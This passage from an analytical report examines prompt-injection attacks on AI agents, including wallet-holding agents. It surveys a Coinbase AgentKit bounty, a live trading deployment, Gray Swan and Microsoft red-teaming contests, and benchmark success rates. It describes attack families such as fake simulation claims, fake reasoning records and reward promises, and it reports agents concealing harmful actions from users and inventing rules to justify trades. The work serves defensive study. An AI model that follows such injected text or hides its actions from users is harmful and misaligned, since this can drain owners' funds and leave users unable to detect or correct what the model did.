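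According to x402warden, Coinbase validated the finding, paid $2,000 and rated it Medium, which the researcher thought too low. The amount matches the Medium tier in the bug bounty rules that Coinbase published in March. For open-source software, that tier covers problems such as crashes and flaws in less commonly used scenarios, a description that seems a poor fit for an attack on a quickstart set-up. Coinbase doesn't appear to have explained the rating in public. It also warns in the rules that closing a paid report doesn't necessarily mean the bug has been fixed, so the bounty is good evidence only that Coinbase took the report seriously.

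Coinbase may regard the missing confirmation step as the developer's job. An earlier description of the toolkit, Coinbase's *AgentKit*, calls it "novel and experimental" and makes users responsible for judging whether its output is appropriate. Coinbase also sells controls that work outside the model. Its *CDP Wallet Policies* describes rules, such as a maximum payment, that the company's systems check whenever a wallet signs a transaction.

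The write-up emphasizes that the researcher filed the report 13 days after Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets. That interval is weak evidence of how quickly attackers find weaknesses in new wallets. Agentic Wallets is a different product from AgentKit, with its own spending limits, and Coinbase started AgentKit in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026).

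Two other publications made the finding look bigger. CraftedSignal's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in a feed of security warnings, calls it "critical". The researcher also published x402warden's *Prompt Injection in Agentic Payment Frameworks* (2026) on the day of the disclosure. It describes the same work without naming Coinbase and presents it as a problem for a whole class of products. Someone compiling a list could count these and the original disclosure as three vulnerabilities, although there was only one demonstration and no loss.

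### DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents trading with real money

Most agents with wallets have not been targets in a prize challenge or a reported theft. The largest well-documented group of these agents traded in DX Terminal Pro, an event that the DX Research Group ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users put real ether into 3,505 vaults, each with its own agent, and the agents traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies on the Base network. All of them used the same model, a version of Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Over 21 days the system called the model 7.5 million times, and each call had to end in a decision to buy, sell or wait.

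In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of control. Owners could set five sliders, for settings such as risk and trading frequency, and write a strategy in their own words. The software turned these into part of the model's prompt, so they influenced the model without binding it. The other limits were in a policy layer, where code checked every proposed trade against a list of permitted tokens, the vault's balance, a maximum trade size and a limit on how far the price could slip before the trade went through.

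The most important security limit was on the key that the agents' software used. It could swap one token for another inside a vault, but it could not withdraw money, change the owner's settings or call other programs on the blockchain. Even an attacker with complete control of the model could not have made it send the money to an outside address. Grok's wallet, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde all lost money through such transfers. The restriction suits a trading agent, but it would have made Lobstar Wilde's gifts impossible.

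Barton and colleagues claim that reliability is a property of this whole "operating layer", meaning everything between the user's wishes and the final transaction, and not of the model alone. Their best evidence comes from tests before the launch. When they moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of the model's reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another test, the agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with rules that they had invented. Changes to the wording, such as telling the model that its past decisions were not precedents, cut that to 3%. (Another language model labelled the reasoning, so these percentages may be somewhat off.)

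In a separate test, the choice of model mattered more. Claude 4 constructed a valid swap 87% of the time and Claude 4.6 96%, and adding the team's controls raised the newer model to 99.9%. The newer model accounted for 9 of the 12.9 percentage points gained, but it cut failures about threefold, from 13% to 4%, while the controls cut them a further fortyfold. Barton and colleagues give no figure for Claude 4 with the controls, which would show whether good controls can make up for a weaker model.

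The event can't answer the question, because every agent used the same model and software. Its headline figure, that 99.9% of valid transactions settled, excludes everything the policy layer rejected. "Reliable" also doesn't mean profitable, since *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median vault ended with about half its starting value and that only 16.2% made a profit.

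### What outsiders could put in front of the agents

Injection depends on who can write text that the agents read. Barton and colleagues describe prompts containing the owner's settings and strategy, market data, the vault's holdings and the agent's own recent history. The agents did not talk to each other, and nothing in the description suggests that they read email, web pages or social media posts. The organisers fixed the list of tokens at the start, so a stranger could not add one with an instruction in its name.

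Owners could write anything to their own agents, but had little to gain by tricking them, since the money was already theirs. If an owner pasted in a strategy written by somebody else, that person could have used it to attack the agent, but could only have caused bad trades, not a withdrawal.

A call to the model tests an agent's resistance to injection only if the call contains an attack. If nobody could get an attack in front of the agents, there were no such tests. If no thief took anything from the 3,505 vaults, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the theft rate at 0.09% per vault, or at one in 2.5 million if every call counted as a trial, but neither bound would be useful for estimating how often injection succeeds.

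Outsiders could more plausibly have influenced the agents through prices. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, as each purchase raised the trading volume that the other agents saw. Someone who already held the token could have profited from such a rush without sending the agents any text. Resistance to injection wouldn't prevent this kind of market manipulation.

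The team's results give some hints about how text might affect these agents. At the lowest setting for trading activity, agents whose owners wrote insistent strategies traded on 3.95% of calls, compared with 1.51% for the other agents. In the team's next system, where most accounts held only simulated money, strategy text often overrode the frequency slider altogether. The owners wrote this text themselves, but an attacker's text in the same part of the prompt might have had a similar effect.

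The team also ran 18,560 model calls with real market data but swapped token names. The models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited the market data. In an open market, anyone can create a token and choose its name, so a trading agent would read text written by strangers. A second DX Terminal Pro with an open list of tokens would provide much more evidence about injection than the first.

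## Prize competitions against simulated agents

The agents in DX Terminal Pro traded with real money, but probably few if any of their 7.5 million model calls contained an attack. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs prize competitions in which every recorded attempt is an attack but the agents are simulated. Human attackers revise their attacks as they go, as in a live game, while the organisers choose the targets and record both failures and successes, as in a laboratory.

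### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with prizes totaling $171,800. Its main sponsor was the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Those models are all old now, so the contest is mainly useful for showing how a low success rate per attempt can lead to complete failure over many attempts.

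Each scenario gave the agent a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the agent, acting as a medical clerk, could look up the records of 100 patients but was told to open only the current user's. The attacker had to obtain another patient's record. Gray Swan (2025) describes an indirect attack in which an entry planted in the log files an agent was analysing got it to give every user access to every file on the system.

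Players saw the agent's response immediately but didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and UK AISI staff decided appeals. The organisers also paid people for finding agents that refused harmless requests, a check that HackMyClaw lacked.

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones:

| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
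|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| A goal that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0% | No figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap between direct and indirect attacks is widest for prohibited actions, which matter most for an agent with a wallet. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent has to use what its tools return, so an instruction hidden there can look like part of the task. But Gray Swan designed separate scenarios for direct and indirect attacks, and the indirect ones may have been easier for attackers.

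These percentages also aren't the chance that a single attempt works. Gray Swan's own table divides successes by chats, which gives a rate of 3.5% across all models, ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The overall figure reported with the direct and indirect rates is 12.7%, nearly twice the highest rate in the table, so the two calculations must count different things. Zou and colleagues describe their denominator as user sessions, each of which may have included several chats. Averaging the rates of the 44 scenarios would also give a higher figure than pooling all attempts if players spent most of their attempts on the hard scenarios.

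### How every model failed every scenario

All 22 models failed repeatedly in all 44 scenarios. Attacks on the most robust model succeeded in only 1.47% of chats, but it faced 110,089 chats, or about 2,500 per scenario, which gives an average of 37 successes in each. Even if one scenario had been ten times harder than average for attackers, the chance of at least one success in 2,500 independent attempts would have been about 97%.

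Whether attackers break a model in every scenario therefore depends partly on how many attempts they make. With 50 attempts per scenario instead of 2,500, the same model with the same average attack success rate would probably have resisted every attack in about half of the scenarios, and in more than half if some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

The leaderboard suggests, however, that the crowd wasn't necessary. The top five players tied at 924 unique breaks each. Since 924 is 21 times 44, each had apparently beaten all 44 scenarios on 21 models. (Gray Swan added two models late, which may be why the maximum wasn't 22 times 44.) At the crowd's average rate, 924 successes would take about 27,000 chats, or roughly 900 a day for the month. The five probably needed far fewer, and they could try an attack that worked on one model on the next.

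For someone who owned an agent in early 2025, those five players' results are more informative than the average, because they suggest that a skilled attacker with a month to spare could expect to succeed at any of the 44 goals. The 1.47% success rate is an average over attempts by players of varying skill. Freysa's 0.21% also combined players of varying skill, but with only one winner, the differences between them couldn't be measured.

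### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested newer models on indirect attacks only, and attackers succeeded in 3.2% of 271,588 chats. Dziemian (2026) describes the three-week contest, which had 464 participants and 13 models, in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The agents included email and shopping assistants, coding agents, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

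The contest defined success more strictly than most. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. One judge checked whether the agent had taken the action. A second judge, a language model, then checked whether the agent's final response revealed the attack or misled the user. The organisers removed the attacker's text from the second judge's input, which made it harder for attackers to manipulate that judge with injected instructions.

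Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. The organisers also report how often a harmful action passed the second test, so it is possible to estimate how often each model took the action at all:

| Model | Harmful action, concealed | Share of harmful actions concealed | Implied rate of harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | 2.1% |
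| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

By this estimate, Opus 4.5 did what the attacker wanted at about four times its headline rate, but usually gave some sign of it. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 17-fold to about eightfold. Concealment matters a great deal if the user can still undo the damage, for example by changing a leaked password, but much less if the agent has sent a cryptocurrency payment. Freysa's payout would have counted as a success however openly the agent described it, so the last column is the fairer comparison with a live game.

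The second judge's errors could also affect the results for the most robust models. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts and took the harmful action in roughly 250 of them. If the judge wrongly cleared the agent in 25 of those 250 cases, the true rate would be about 0.7% instead of the reported 0.5%.

Capability was a poor guide to robustness. Attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar scores on a difficult science test. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models did better. CAISI concludes that such contests can help people compare the risks of models before adopting one, which seems reasonable when the differences are this large.

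### Successes that kept pace with attempts

The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, and Dziemian reports no sign of a plateau. Players could reuse a working attack in other scenarios, and each success counted again, so successes could keep growing at this rate even if attackers were exploiting only a few weaknesses. Successes against some models came faster when players found an attack that worked widely.

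Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results (the organisers left out four from a preliminary round), but beat Opus 4.5 in only 13. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had the same 0.5% chance of success, and attackers had spread their attempts evenly, they would have beaten it in about 30 scenarios. The successes against Opus 4.5 were evidently concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

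The other 24 were not necessarily safe. If the attempts were spread evenly, each received about 320, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate after 320 failures at 0.9%, which is higher than the model's average rate. The most robust model in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge had faced about eight times as many attempts per scenario, so some of Opus 4.5's better record may come from facing fewer attempts. The concealment test also improved its record.

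Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is a serious risk because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate applies only to attacks, and most emails and web pages aren't attacks. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 items a day and one in a thousand is an attack as good as the average attempt in the contest. The agent would face five attacks a day, and about every 40 days one would succeed and stay hidden. That is still much too often for an agent that can empty its owner's account, but the frequency depends as much on how common attacks are as on how well the model resists them.

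The organisers warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker often has to guess both. Contestants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so Gemini 2.5 Pro faced nearly 20,000 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable throughout the contest, so uneven effort is unlikely to explain the main differences in their rates.

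Each attack also had only one turn. An attacker could revise a failed attack and try again, but could not plant one piece of text, wait for the agent to act on it and follow up with another. The organisers call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the attackers saw so much. That holds at most for attackers of the same skill, since the average includes many poor attempts. An expert working on one model could succeed in considerably more than 0.5% of attempts.

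### Transfer between models

A contest with many models can also show whether an attack on one works on another, which none of the live games could test while they were running. After the Arena closed, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. In the other direction, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. (Some attacks failed even when rerun on the model they had originally beaten.)

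The Agent Red Teaming Challenge had produced the same asymmetry. Zou, one of its organisers, put the share of attacks that carry over to other models at 15–50% in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so someone who uses a second model to check the first one's actions would probably do better to choose one from another company.

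The organisers of the Arena suggest that attacks on the most robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, but selection could explain much of the pattern without such weaknesses. Suppose attacks differ only in strength, and the models are vulnerable to the same kind of pressure in different degrees, so that any attack above a certain strength beats a given model. Every attack that beats the strongest model will then beat all the others, while most attacks that beat the weakest model will fail against the rest.

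Even this simple explanation requires the models to have related weaknesses, because otherwise attacks that beat Opus 4.5 would be no more likely than other attacks to beat the rest. The exact percentages are less certain, since 44 attacks is a small sample. A transfer rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and more if several attacks were variations on one idea.

Attacks transferred poorly in the APort replay, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Gray Swan's result. The APort replay included thousands of messages regardless of quality, while Gray Swan reran only attacks that had already beaten a model. Gray Swan's result suggests that a thief who can beat the strongest model available has a good chance against an agent built on a weaker one. The thief can also practise on the strong model in private, where no owner will see the failed attempts.

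Some attacks worked in new settings with almost no changes. In the most widespread family, the attacker told the agent that it was in a simulation with special controls. These attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant apparently wrote all 63 versions in this family, so a single person can noticeably change a contest's results.

However, the agents really were in a simulation. If a model detected signs of this, such as a shop or inbox that didn't quite make sense, it would have been more likely to accept the attacker's story. The same attack might do worse against an agent with a real inbox, but the contest results can't show whether it would, because all of the inboxes were simulated.

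Other broad families of attack included fake records of the model's own reasoning and promises of reward or punishment. The three most successful families had success rates of 4.0% to 4.3%, not far above the overall 3.2%, so the choice of family explains little of why some attacks worked and others failed. The organisers turned off the models' reasoning by default, and fake reasoning might work differently on a model that produces its own. In the one comparison they made, reasoning helped slightly, as 30% of the rerun attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without.

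### Varying the defence

Gray Swan's two contests compared models, while LLMail-Inject, an earlier contest run by Microsoft and academic partners, also compared defences. From December 2024 to February 2025, players emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it do something its user hadn't asked for. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* reports 621 participants in 224 teams, 370,724 submissions and a prize pool of $10,000.

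The organisers combined several email scenarios with two models and several defences, and made each combination a separate level. Some defences scanned the email's text or the model's internal activity for attacks. Another used a second language model as a judge, and another marked outside text so that the assistant could recognise it. The hardest levels used all the defences together. Players knew which defence they faced, so they could design attacks for it.

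This arrangement lets researchers compare two levels that differ only in the defence, which a single live agent doesn't allow. The winners' scores show only that the defences could be beaten in many combinations. The top two teams each solved 36 levels and the next two 35, but a solved level could have taken one submission or thousands. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides the submissions as a public dataset, so other researchers can examine the failed ones too. Several of the winning contestants co-wrote the paper.

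LLMail-Inject also shows that indirect injection is possible when attackers can't read the agent's responses, although this may make it harder. The overall winner complained about this restriction, yet solved 36 levels. The HackMyClaw agent hardly ever answered either, but the comparison is limited because LLMail-Inject's players presumably learned whether each submission had worked, and the models they attacked, GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-3, were much weaker than Opus 4.6.

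In March 2025 Microsoft opened a second round with two scenarios from the first and stronger defences. These included a blocklist built from successful first-round submissions and designed to catch paraphrases as well as exact copies. Reusing scenarios made it easier to attribute a change in the results to the new defences, though returning players would also have improved.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) is a benchmark whose designers held a more recent competition, Security Arena, in March and April 2026. According to the paper, participants submitted 21 automated attackers and 20 defenders, all built on the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, so differences in the results come from the software around the model. Because the attackers were programs, the contest is weaker evidence about what a determined person can do.

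It also shows how much a defence's average result depends on the choice of scenarios. The organisers ran their own basic attacker against their basic defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never won.

### What simulation leaves out

The main advantage of these contests over live games is their record of failures. The single success in 482 messages to Freysa gave a confidence interval whose upper end was about 160 times its lower end. The roughly 60 successes in 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 give an interval of about 0.4% to 0.6% when the attempts are treated as independent. Players learned and reused their own attacks, so the attempts were not independent, but even a generous correction would leave a much narrower range than Freysa's. The Arena also continued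 after each success, which avoids the bias of stopping at the first one.

Because the organisers control the scenarios, they can test different models in the same one. Hiding the models' names makes it harder for players to target a famous model or avoid one with a strong reputation. King Arthur's results can't be compared with Freysa's in this way because nearly everything about the two games differed.

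Apart from the weaknesses of its model, a simulated agent has only those its designers gave it. The Grok theft depended on how two companies' products were connected. A contest could reproduce that connection now that it is known, but the contest's designers probably wouldn't have thought of it beforehand. AIXBT's compromised dashboard wouldn't appear in such a contest.

Simulation also leaves out protections. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organisers asked developers to turn off the filters that some normally run alongside their models. This measures the model more clearly, but an attack that succeeded in the contest might have failed against the finished product. The contest also did not test a spending limit such as Bankr's $500 default. The attack success rates could therefore be too high for a well-protected agent. They could also be too low for an agent that a thief can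 approach through several products over several weeks.

The artificial setting may also affect the models. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using simulated tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding sessions, and the organisers suspect that these looked more like the material used in safety training. If they are right, more realistic material would also have lowered the rates in the other scenarios. Developers may instead have trained hardest against attacks on coding agents. The organisers plan to rebuild some of the tool scenarios from real transcripts, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

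### The rounds of 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena often enough to track newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. Gray Swan also builds benchmarks from the attacks, and *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

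By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 public competitions, 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. The newest competition, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This range is as wide as in the earlier Arena, so the choice of model still makes a large difference. Rates from different competitions shouldn't be read as a trend, though, because Gray Swan collects jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, and the scenarios and definitions of success change from one competition to the next.

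Other companies have started similar contests. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a game with $100,000 in prizes that ran from 31 August to 29 September. Players had to manipulate the agents of a fictional criminal organisation to get through a series of gates, and the highest scorer in each act won. CrowdStrike sells protection for AI agents and designed the game partly to teach people about attacks. Its agents are puzzles, like the bank clerk at the APort Vault's first level, so a high success rate among players would be weak evidence about the agents companies use.

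Gray Swan's largest contest so far is meant to be somewhat closer to real products. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the Indirect Prompt Injection Black challenge opened on 20 October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that developers put around a model when they sell it as an agent.

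Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models on the public Arena now have their safeguards in place. Attackers therefore face more of the finished system than they did when the organisers asked for filters to be off, so a lower success rate wouldn't necessarily mean the models had improved. The environments are still simulated, partly because the agents have become capable enough to cause trouble outside them. Gray Swan tests whether agents could break out, monitors what they do and requires a person to supervise each one. The company doesn't appear to have published the results yet.

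## How live results compare with laboratory benchmarks

Many of the attacks in current laboratory benchmarks come from Gray Swan's contests. The company reruns successful attacks on newer models, and developers publish the scores when they release a model. The same model can score below 1% on one benchmark and above 60% on another, so any comparison with a live game depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

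### How a benchmark works

A benchmark starts with fixed scenarios, each specifying a legitimate task, a place where the attacker can put text, and a harmful action that counts as a successful attack. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wants the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

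The tester can then take attacks from a stored list, which is easy to reuse and gives every model the same test, but developers can train their models on it. The tester can instead adapt the attacks to the agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop of proposing attacks, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the method. Either a person or a program can run the loop. In the paper's main automated version, one language model wrote new attacks after reading earlier ones, and another graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The attacker could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario.

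The grades matter because a plain verdict of success or failure doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. Without them, the program would search more or less at random. HackMyClaw's players had to search in roughly that way, because the agent hardly ever replied.

Scoring is mostly automatic. When success means calling a particular tool with particular details, a program can check the agent's actions directly, which is about as reliable as an on-chain record. Other criteria need a language model as judge. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 32 of the 41 scenarios used both methods, seven used only the program and two used only the judge. The judge graded the agent's final response from 0 to 10, with a cutoff of 7 that the organisers chose from experience with earlier contests and did not tune on the new data.

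An automated attacker may also learn to exploit the scoring instead of fooling the agent. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, although the higher score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Good benchmarks also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, a check that HackMyClaw lacked.

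### One model, five success rates

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has at least five published success rates:

| Test | What counts as a trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Each chat, by players of any skill | 0.5% |
| Rerun of 2,679 attacks that had beaten some model | Each stored attack | 2.5% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | One attempt | 4.7% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | Up to 10 attempts | 33.6% |
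| Benchmark of strong attacks | Up to 100 attempts | 63% |

The 0.5% rate is low partly because it includes beginners' attempts and experts' early drafts, which the rerun leaves out. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, so every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. About 67 of them worked on Opus 4.5 in the rerun. The set included 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 during the contest, and at least half of those, or 22, worked again. Attacks written for other models therefore succeeded at most 1.7% of the time.

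Changing the set of attacks can also change how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the open competition (8.5%), but in the rerun it did better (45%) than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the last three figures, which come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark. A rate of 63% was a good result at the time, compared with rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

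If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The reported rates are 33.6% and 63%, so the prediction is close for 10 attempts but far too high for 100. Differences between scenarios could explain this. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the expected rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100, which closely match all three reported results.

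Correlated attempts could produce the same pattern. If an attacker's hundred attempts are mostly variations on a few ideas, they will tend to fail together, and someone with a different idea might still succeed. Having new attackers try the scenarios that withstood every attempt would help separate the two explanations. Both probably contribute. Even a scenario with no successes in 100 attempts could have a success rate of one in 10,000.

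The average can mislead the owner of a particular agent about its risk. If the simple two-group explanation is right, an agent in the vulnerable group has a 54% chance of being successfully attacked within 10 attempts, while an agent in the other group has no chance. A live game tests one agent in one setting, so the result depends heavily on which group the agent is in.

### What motivated people add

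Nasr and colleagues come closest to measuring what paid attackers add, because they used stored, automated and human attacks on the same defences. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the researchers' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

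For the injection defences, they mostly used scenarios from AgentDojo. These are some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Defence | What it does | Stored attack | Automated search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
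| PIGuard | Flags text that looks like an injection | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect when tested only with the stored attack. PIGuard resists the search better than the other defences, but with it the agent completes only about half as many ordinary tasks. The stored attack's results are even more misleading for a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini. The stored attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence.

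The researchers collected human attacks through a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, less than Freysa's single winner received. The participants and the automated search faced the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The participants together beat all 29, the search beat 20 (69%), and the stored attack beat none.

This result compares a crowd with a single run of a program, so it doesn't show that people are much better attackers than programs. Up to several hundred people attacked each combination, while the program got one try of up to 800 queries and usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them beat 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two beat fewer than the program did. The crowd's advantage therefore seems to come largely from having many people with different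 ideas. This suggests that the number of serious attackers in a live-money challenge is more informative than the number of messages.

The contest also shows why a crowd's success rate per attempt is a poor measure of a defence. The organisers set each task with and without the defence and didn't tell participants which was which. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, 9.3% of attempts succeeded without PromptGuard, a detector that blocks suspicious text, and 23.8% succeeded with it. The detector can hardly have made attacks easier. More likely, different people attempted the two versions, or participants perfected attacks on one version and reused them on the other. Success rates in two rounds of a live game could differ for the same reasons.

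Knowing the defence helped attackers, though not always by much. On Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time when given full details of how it worked. The improvement supports Willison's preference for games with open prompts and code, but the 76% rate suggests that secrecy would not have protected MELON for long.

The study has two gaps that matter for agents with wallets. The researchers left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they thought them less realistic for agents at the time, although Freysa had paid out its prize pool in November 2024 and a stranger had taken about 4 ether from Grok's wallet in March 2025. They also left out defences in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any outside text. The design of these defences would have blocked most of the attacks, much as every transfer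 failed at the top level of the APort Vault. Such defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

The models and automated attackers in the study are more than a year old. Human attackers may have less of an advantage over automated ones now, since a newer automated attacker from Gray Swan has succeeded in every coding scenario it tried against some of Anthropic's 2026 models.

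### Scores for the models of 2026

The most detailed recent scores come from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the previous version, Opus 4.8.

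By the next system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5's rose to 6.5%, from the 2.8% that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives for July. Newer attacks probably account for much of the increase, although the second test also used a somewhat different set-up. An owner still relying on the July figure a few months later would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

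Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% within 15 attempts on the larger benchmark. This should be compared with Opus 5's 4.8%, not its 2.0%, so the improvement is nearly fivefold. However, it rests on only five successes in 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1, and all but a few of the successes appear to have involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two models are the same underneath, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Similar safeguards greatly affected Fable 5.1's injection scores, so a score for Fable 5.2 may not apply to Mythos 5.2.

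OpenAI's models did worse on the July benchmark. Against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, 3.1% of single attempts succeeded, as did 20.0% of attackers with 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was only slightly lower than GPT-5.5's 20.8%, and the other two versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. If each attempt against Sol had independently had a 3.1% chance of success, about 38% of attackers would have succeeded within 15 attempts instead of 20.0%, so Sol's failures were also concentrated in some scenarios.

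These comparisons appear in a competitor's document, but Gray Swan built the benchmark with several developers and two government institutes. A bigger concern is that attacks tend to work best on the models that contestants originally attacked. Anthropic now makes the comparison fairer by leaving out models that were targets in the contests. It tested its own models without protections specific to injection, while other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have had such protections. If anything, that difference would have favoured the other companies.

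OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included prompt injection scores, but VentureBeat noted that it did not separate them by type of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. The newer GPT-6 series may be considerably more robust, but GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% attack success rate in Gray Swan's November contest can't be compared with GPT-5.6 Terra's 30.4%. The 0.3% is a rate for single attempts and includes jailbreaks, while the 30.4% is for success within 15 attempts.

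### The same model on different surfaces

A low attack success rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic reported that it had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external injection benchmark. In July, its attack success rate on that benchmark was 2.6% within 15 attempts. But in Anthropic's test of browser agents, 29.7% of single attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without added safeguards. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 5.9%, but far better on the browser test, at 0.93%.

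Opus 4.8's results varied just as much. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, 7.0% in a coding test and 31.5% in the browser test. Each rate is accurate only for one set of attacks and one kind of agent.

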